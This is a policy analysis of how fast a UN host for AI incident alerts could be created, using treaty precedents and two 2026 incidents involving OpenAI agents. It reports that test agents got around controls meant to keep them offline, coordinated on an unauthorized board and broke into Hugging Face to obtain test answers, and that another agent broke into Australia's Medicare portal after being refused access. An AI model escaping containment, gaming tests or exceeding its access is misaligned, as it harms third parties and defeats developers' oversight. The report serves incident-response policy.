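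The dates below come mainly from the schedule in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue*, the UN FAQ and IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before the first consultation | 22 September 2024 to 17 January 2025 | 117 |
| Consultations before a draft existed | to 19 March | 61 |
| Zero draft to first revision | to 15 May | 57 |
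| Three more revisions | to 17 July | 63 |
| Last revision to adoption | to 26 August | 40 |
| Preparing the call for candidates | to 25 September | 30 |
| Call open | to 31 October | 36 |
| Choosing 40 members | to 4 February 2026 | 96 |
| Appointment by the Assembly | to 12 February | 8 |
| Wait before the first meeting | to 3 March | 19 |
| Writing the preliminary report | to 1 July | 120 |
| **Total** | | **647** |

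Governments spent 338 days on the terms, but had no draft for the first 178. The Assembly does much of its work between September and December, which may explain part of the wait, although it approved ODET in the same months.

The negotiation moved fairly quickly once there was a draft. Delegates read through the zero draft five times between 1 April and 12 May, and the first revision three times in nine days. On 4 June, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain who led the talks, told delegations that the negotiation was entering its "final stage", but adoption took another 83 days.

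Finding the members took another 170 days. More than half of that time was spent choosing the 40 names, which had to balance regions, sexes and levels of development. An alerting desk wouldn't need such a list, because its duty officers can be ordinary UN staff.

The July 2026 report was preliminary. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promised its first comprehensive report for 2027. Governments are to discuss it in New York in May 2027, about 32 months after they agreed to create the Panel.

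### What the negotiators changed

The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) summarized what the two ambassadors had heard from governments by February 2025. The Panel would do horizon scanning and offer "early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies". This meant warnings about trends, but the phrase would have given supporters of an alerting function some wording to build on. The zero draft that followed, as quoted by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), still called for "timely and adaptive outputs". By the second revision in June, both phrases had been removed.

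Most of the other changes concerned who would control the Panel. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a two-tier body. The Secretary-General would choose the 20 experts in charge, and the Assembly would elect 40 advisers to help them. In the first revision, the ambassadors merged the tiers into one panel of 40 and let a committee select its members. Governments would elect half of the committee through a new "Plenary on AI", which would meet twice a year and discuss the Panel's work, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*.

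The committee and the Plenary stayed in the draft for twenty days. In the second revision, the ambassadors dropped both, let the Secretary-General propose the members after an open call, and removed the names of the UN bodies that would supply staff (CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*). This probably saved months, because governments would otherwise have had to set up the Plenary and hold an election before anyone could choose the scientists.

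The Panel's main task hardly changed after the second revision. In the 83 days between that revision and the adopted text, negotiators added only the words "evidence-based" to the UN General Assembly's description of the Panel's assessments. They spent the time making the military exclusion explicit, turning the disclosure of conflicts of interest from a request into a requirement, and disputing how firm a later agreement on AI governance should be.

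On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández put the fourth revision under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects before a deadline, in this case 1 p.m. the next day. A government very likely objected, because the UN General Assembly adopted a different text in August. In the fourth revision, the ambassadors had added a cap on members from any one employer or institution and deleted both the cap on members of any one nationality and the promise to consider governments' own nominees. The Assembly restored both deleted items and kept the new cap.

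The UN record of the meeting on 26 August shows no vote on the Panel. The United States demanded a vote that morning on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it. It could have opposed the Panel then too, but did not do so until the Assembly appointed its members in February. When a new body needs a second decision before it can start, its opponents have another opportunity to stop it.

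Shortening the text also had drawbacks. In June 2025, Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) expressed serious doubts that the Panel and the Dialogue would be transparent and effective, though it acknowledged improvements in the first revision. The resolution also gives little guidance on how the Panel's members should work. The UN reported that, on the day the Assembly appointed them, the British delegate asked them to agree on rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements, and to publish those rules. The forty scientists can settle such questions after they start, but a duty desk could not, because governments would want to know beforehand who may send an alert and on what grounds.

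### What speeds creation up

#### A recent disaster

The 1986 convention on reporting nuclear accidents is the best evidence that a disaster can speed up agreement. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April, and the Soviet Union said nothing in public until workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation two days later. On 5 May, the leaders of the G7 called for a convention on reporting nuclear accidents. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, backed a system of prompt warning in a televised speech on 14 May, and a week later the IAEA's Board agreed to convene experts. They met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and drafted two conventions, one on notification and one on assistance. Governments adopted both on 26 September, 153 days after the explosion.

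A disaster does not always have this effect. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed a binding amendment on reactor safety, but in 2015 governments adopted a non-binding declaration instead. The Swiss proposal could have required expensive changes to existing plants, whereas a duty to notify costs a government almost nothing until it has an accident. In cost, an AI alerting function is closer to a duty to notify.

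The breach at Hugging Face has already had some effect. On 21 September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control and indicated that an independent supervisory body was needed, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The response was quick, but it was only a declaration, and it came from about a ninth of the UN's members. No AI incident has yet frightened as many governments at once as Chernobyl did when it sent fallout over much of Europe.

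#### A ready draft

The experts in Vienna worked from guidelines the IAEA had published in January 1985 on which nuclear events to report to other countries and what information to include. The guidelines were not binding and governments had largely ignored them, but after Chernobyl they gave the drafters a list of contents and a set of terms. Much of the remaining argument was over political questions, such as whether to include accidents with nuclear weapons.

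ODET had a similar advantage, because Guterres gave the Assembly a written plan with posts and costs. The Assembly approved a reduced version 46 days later. By contrast, the Panel's negotiators had no draft for nearly six months.

Having a draft text is not enough to create a body when countries disagree on substance, as the failed body in the table shows. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but provides no inspectors. Its members began negotiating an inspection system in 1995, and by March 2001 the chairman had produced a complete text of about 210 pages, which included an organization to run the system. In July, the United States rejected the text, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would put the secrets of its biodefense programs and drug companies at risk. The talks collapsed within weeks.

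An AI agency with inspectors would face much the same objection, since AI companies have the same kind of secrets and many are American, but a voluntary warning service would not.

#### Existing staff and money

Borrowing staff shortens the time a new body needs after the founding decision. UNMEER took three days, ODET eight days and UN Women six months, and all three inherited people or offices. The Panel had an existing secretariat but needed new members, and took ten months. IPBES had to find a secretariat, choose its topics and recruit hundreds of volunteer authors, and took almost four years.

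None of this shortened the 44 months of negotiation over UN Women. Having existing staff may even prolong negotiations, because some governments want to protect the offices concerned.

Running the Panel on existing resources made it easier to approve because delegates avoided a budget fight, but it left the Panel dependent on donors. A desk staffed around the clock could not run that way, so its supporters would have to accept a budget fight and the delay it would cause.

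#### No treaty to ratify

The table only weakly supports the idea that a body without a treaty is quicker to create. IPBES was the slowest even though it needed no ratification, and the 1986 convention, which is a treaty, took under six months from proposal to entry into force.

The number of ratifications matters more. The 1986 convention needed only three states to enter into force, and a state could join by signature alone if its own law allowed. The IAEA's Statute needed 18, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. Getting them took nine months, after nearly three years of negotiation. A short AI treaty could take effect quickly if it needed only a few members, though at first it would bind only those few.

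#### A strong sponsor

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA to the General Assembly, and President Chirac of France called for a biodiversity panel at a conference in Paris. Even with these sponsors, the IAEA took about three years to found and the biodiversity panel took about seven. Costa Rica and Spain, which have far less power, guided the Scientific Panel on AI from first consultation to adoption in just over seven months.

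The fast cases had no determined opponent. In 1986, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted the same thing for a few months. In 2014, no government wanted to be seen blocking help against Ebola. By contrast, Eisenhower's proposal moved slowly until the Soviet Union joined the negotiations seriously.

The sponsors of an AI alerting desk would first need to find out what the United States would tolerate without supporting. Finland and Norway could be good sponsors, but the institution Guterres mentioned when he welcomed their declaration would set standards, enable verification and convene states. If they included the desk in that package, it would have to wait for the verification arrangements.

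Seven successes and one failure cannot prove any of this, and several of these factors tend to occur together. The order in the table is still consistent with the pattern, since the 1986 convention had nearly all of the factors and the biodiversity panel had hardly any besides its sponsor.

### How soon each host could send an alert

The estimates below run from a formal proposal in January 2027 to the point when the host could send a verified alert, since the date of the first real alert would depend on when an incident happened. The estimates assume that no AI disaster occurs first, that the United States objects but does not campaign to stop the project, and that governments pay enough of their dues for the UN to hire.

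| Host | First checked alert | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Trial run in ODET, with UNOCC taking calls | 6 to 12 months | The Secretary-General approves it himself, analysts come on loan and only willing governments take part |
| Unit in ODET with an Assembly mandate | 12 to 28 months | 3 to 11 months for the mandate, up to 6 for the budget, 7 for hiring and 2 to 4 for drills |
| Separate office in the Secretariat | 18 to 50 months | At best, the Panel's 11 months of negotiation plus hiring; at worst, as slow as UN Women |
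| ITU | 19 to 24 months, or about 5 years | The shorter range needs the Council to accept the present mandate and fund the desk from 2028; otherwise the 2030 conference decides |
| The Panel | 18 to 30 months | The Assembly changes its terms at the review of the Compact and pays for duty staff |
| New treaty agency | 4 to 11 years | Between the IAEA's pace and that of IPBES |

The estimate of seven months for hiring is based on Anthony Banbury's figure of 213 days for the average UN recruitment. That figure is a decade old, and AI analysts may take longer to find. Borrowing analysts from safety institutes would avoid most of this delay, which is the main reason the estimate for the trial run is so much shorter.

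Setting up contact points would probably be the slowest part of the trial. The cyber directory opened about nine months after governments agreed to create it. ODET could start with the thirty or forty countries that reply first, but it would then be alerting only a minority of the UN's members and would have to make that clear to everyone else.

The range for a unit with a mandate is wide because its two precedents, ODET and the Panel, took very different lengths of time. Three months might be enough for the mandate if the Assembly treated the unit as an addition to ODET, as it treated ODET as an enlargement of the envoy's office. Governments could easily take as long as they did over the Panel if they wanted a say in who ran the unit, which incidents counted and who saw the evidence.

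A serious AI disaster would shorten the time in every row except perhaps the first, but nobody can say by how much. After Chernobyl, governments needed five months to agree on a duty to notify, with guidelines already published and the IAEA already operating. A similar duty might follow an AI disaster just as fast, but governments would have nowhere to send notifications unless a working desk existed to receive them.

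The short treaty on notification could proceed separately. A reasonable guess is that it would take three or four years without a disaster, close to the 44 months the IAEA Statute took from proposal to entry into force.

Supporters can save the most time by preparing a draft before they propose anything. Qinghua Lu, a member of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, pointed out in September that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity already rely on incident reporting, so nobody has to invent the rules from scratch. Two or three governments could adapt those rules into a draft resolution of a few pages, with a list of triggering events, a notification form and a costed staff table. If they presented it on the first day of negotiations, they could avoid most of the 178 days that the Panel's negotiators spent without a text.

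## One real incident traced through each possible host

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took nine days to find out that its own agents were responsible, and it told Hugging Face the day it found out. At best, an AI alerting function might have shortened those nine days by three or four. In a second case, OpenAI knew about a break-in at Australia's Medicare portal for a month before it told the government, and a duty to notify might have prevented most of that delay.

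### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in a closed environment. They got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and broke in to get them. About 1,200 agents used a message board that nobody had authorized, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of an outside investigation. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

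OpenAI's technical report of 26 August dates the break-in from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped it themselves. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, attributed the break-in to an autonomous system running on an unknown AI model. The company had already told the police, and it advised users to replace their access tokens, which programs use as passwords.

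OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. On 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged activity that seemed unrelated. While investigating it on 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face's records of the attack also contained the address of one of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

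Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test and let it continue. On 5 July, they found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of an internal system and took it offline, but the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but it is the company's own judgment in hindsight.

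Most of the dates come from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on a total of six days that three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, spent at the company. It covers what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, a period OpenAI chose, so it is little help in checking when OpenAI's staff understood what was happening. The date of Hugging Face's disclosure, at least, is independent of OpenAI. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* also gives five days between that disclosure and OpenAI's announcement.

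### A thought experiment with four hosts

The table below is a thought experiment based on ODET, the ITU and the Panel as they are now. The last row assumes that the small alerting unit in ODET already existed, that UNOCC's watch officers answered its calls, and that governments had named contact points. Nobody had a duty to notify any of these hosts, so each date is the earliest on which a willing company could realistically have done so.

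| Host | Who could have notified it, and when | Who would have judged the report | What it could have sent, and to whom | Where it would have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODET | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, from 20 July | Programme officers, with no analyst on call | A copy of Hugging Face's statement to diplomatic missions in New York, perhaps on 17 July | Triage |
| ITU | The same companies on the same dates | Its cybersecurity staff, or an outside company they asked for help | A technical notice to national regulators and cyber teams, probably days later | Deciding, because the case looked like cybercrime, which members exclude from its cybersecurity work |
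| The Panel | Nobody, since it has no channel for notifications; members could have read the news on 16 July | Members who know AI security | A thematic brief for all governments; the real one appeared on 21 September | Receiving |
| AI desk with UNOCC | Hugging Face by telephone, between 13 and 16 July; OpenAI, on 20 July | An analyst on call, with help from a safety institute | A short unconfirmed warning to all contact points within about two hours, and an update on 20 or 21 July | Escalating, because it could not order OpenAI to stop its tests |

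ODET would have added very little. Hugging Face's statement was public on 16 July, and a copy sent through a diplomatic mission might not have reached a government's security staff until the following week.

The ITU would have had better evidence than in most AI incidents, because the victim, Hugging Face, held much of it, including a log of more than 17,000 events. With Hugging Face's permission, an outside company could have studied the log, much as Kaspersky studied the Flame malware for the ITU in 2012. Such a study might have explained how the attack worked, but probably not who was behind it. ITU officials would also have had to justify taking up a case that was already with the police.

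The Panel's brief came too late to help users who needed to replace their access tokens in July.

#### What the watch-room desk could have added

A warning from the desk on 16 July would have reported that an autonomous AI system had attacked a major AI platform and advised users to replace their tokens and check their accounts. Some governments would have learned of the attack sooner. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, for example, published *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's statement.

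In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said its agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. If on 16 July the desk had sent out the signs of the attack, the owners of those services could have started searching for them then.

The desk might have achieved more by asking the leading AI developers whether one of their systems was responsible. An analyst could have asked each developer's on-call engineer to look for the addresses and accounts that appeared in Hugging Face's log. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact on 17 July but did not find the connection until they compared credentials three days later. At best, OpenAI would have recognized its own system on 16 or 17 July and stopped the tests before its agents broke further into Hugging Face's network on 19 July.

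That version is optimistic. Hugging Face may not have noticed OpenAI's address in its log by 16 July, and an engineer searching in a hurry could have wrongly answered no. The police might also have asked Hugging Face to keep such details private.

The desk would also have needed a fairly broad threshold. Gomez and colleagues want immediate reports when a system evades its developer's control, but on 16 July nobody knew whose system it was, and Hugging Face assumed it was dealing with an attacker. The warning would have had to go out under Gomez and colleagues' lower "alert" level, which covers cases where no single party has all the facts.

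Analysts at the desk would have faced a problem that Hugging Face discovered only during the attack. Its staff first tried to analyze the log with commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, ran it on their own computers, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. A UN desk with five analysts could hardly read 17,000 events by hand, so the desk or a partner institute should have such a model ready before an incident.

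The desk could not have forced OpenAI to explain itself. Even American legislators had to ask for a briefing, which the two leading members of a cybersecurity subcommittee did on 31 July in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026).

#### Why no host could have warned Hugging Face in time

OpenAI would have had to tell somebody about the earlier signs to prevent the break-in, but existing laws did not clearly require it to report even the attack itself. Mission Local reported that a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. If it had, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it.

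The EU's AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But that duty begins only when a company puts a model on the market, and the model mainly responsible was internal, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. The argument that the duty did not apply is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that also took part.

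If a rule on near misses had made OpenAI notify the desk on 5 July, the company could have reported that an intruder had taken over an internal system during a period of cybersecurity testing. OpenAI could not have named Hugging Face as the next target, so the desk could only have told other developers to check their own test environments. That would still have been useful, because Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

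### The Medicare portal as a check

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test. When one government website refused it access to non-public data, it broke into another, Medicare's statistics portal, and read non-public files, including aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

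OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), and emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The table compares the delays in the two cases.

| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Could a UN host have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the break-in until OpenAI knew | 9 days | About 54 days | Only if somebody else noticed first |
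| From then until OpenAI told the victim | Same day | 30 days | Yes, if companies had a duty to notify |
| From then until the national cyber agency knew | Not public | 5 days | Partly, through a contact point that answers at any hour |

OpenAI did not know about the Medicare breach for nearly two-thirds of the 84 days before the email. Government systems missed it too, so nobody could have notified any host before August. OpenAI found the breach during a review that followed the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). If Hugging Face had not caught the agents in July, the breach might have stayed hidden for much longer.

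#### The month OpenAI waited

The next 30 days of delay were avoidable. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had spent them "validating and investigating the facts". A rule requiring companies to report within 24 hours of the first credible evidence would have alerted Australia on about 12 August, four weeks earlier. Such a rule would have to accept incomplete notifications, as the 1986 nuclear convention does. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologizes for the company's response. In October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and said the company would support mandatory reporting.

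In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI notified the victim within hours without any such duty. But Hugging Face was already searching publicly for its attacker, so OpenAI's silence would have been hard to defend. A legal deadline would probably make the most difference when the victim hasn't noticed the attack.

#### The days lost in Canberra

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government documents released in November to reconstruct the days after OpenAI's email arrived. OpenAI sent it at 2:42 on a Thursday morning to a mailbox meant for tips from the public, and nobody opened it for almost 36 hours. Services Australia's security staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency), and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of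 the incident on 19 September.

A duty officer could have saved the first day and a half by telephoning a national contact point. Services Australia would still have needed time to check the claim. OpenAI has a team in Australia that could have made the call, so one company doesn't need a UN host to warn one government.

The host would have been more useful to other countries. OpenAI disclosed six more cases of misbehaving agents in the week before Australia went public. A desk that received all such notifications could have noticed that agents doing ordinary research were breaking into websites, and advised governments to check their own data portals.

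But Australia might not have notified the desk. Services Australia rated the breach "low" in impact, and its security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. If governments notified a host only about incidents that caused serious harm, this one would have gone unreported. It would be safer to base the duty to notify on the kind of event, such as an AI agent entering a foreign government's system without permission, and to let companies notify the host directly.

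### Where the time went

In both cases, the longest delay was inside OpenAI, before anyone there understood what its agents had done. Better monitoring by developers might have shortened it. So might a rule requiring staff to report near misses outside the company, since the first signs of trouble came more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A bigger UN watch room would not have shortened that delay, though the watch-room desk might have saved three or four days in finding the source of the attack. In the Medicare case, the most that could have been saved was the 30 days, and that depended far more on a legal deadline than on the choice of host.

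Two cases from one company are weak evidence about incidents in general. Both were break-ins by agents in internal tests, and both did limited damage. A faulty model harming patients in many countries would be a much better test of a worldwide alert, because hospitals could act on an alert while the harm was still going on. If thieves copied a model, there might be no victim outside the company to raise the alarm. Both cases were also eventually discovered, so we cannot infer from them how long other incidents stay hidden.

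The developer does not always find out first, either. When AI agents took over a German wiki, outside researchers discovered them before OpenAI or the EU's AI Office did, The Next Web reported.
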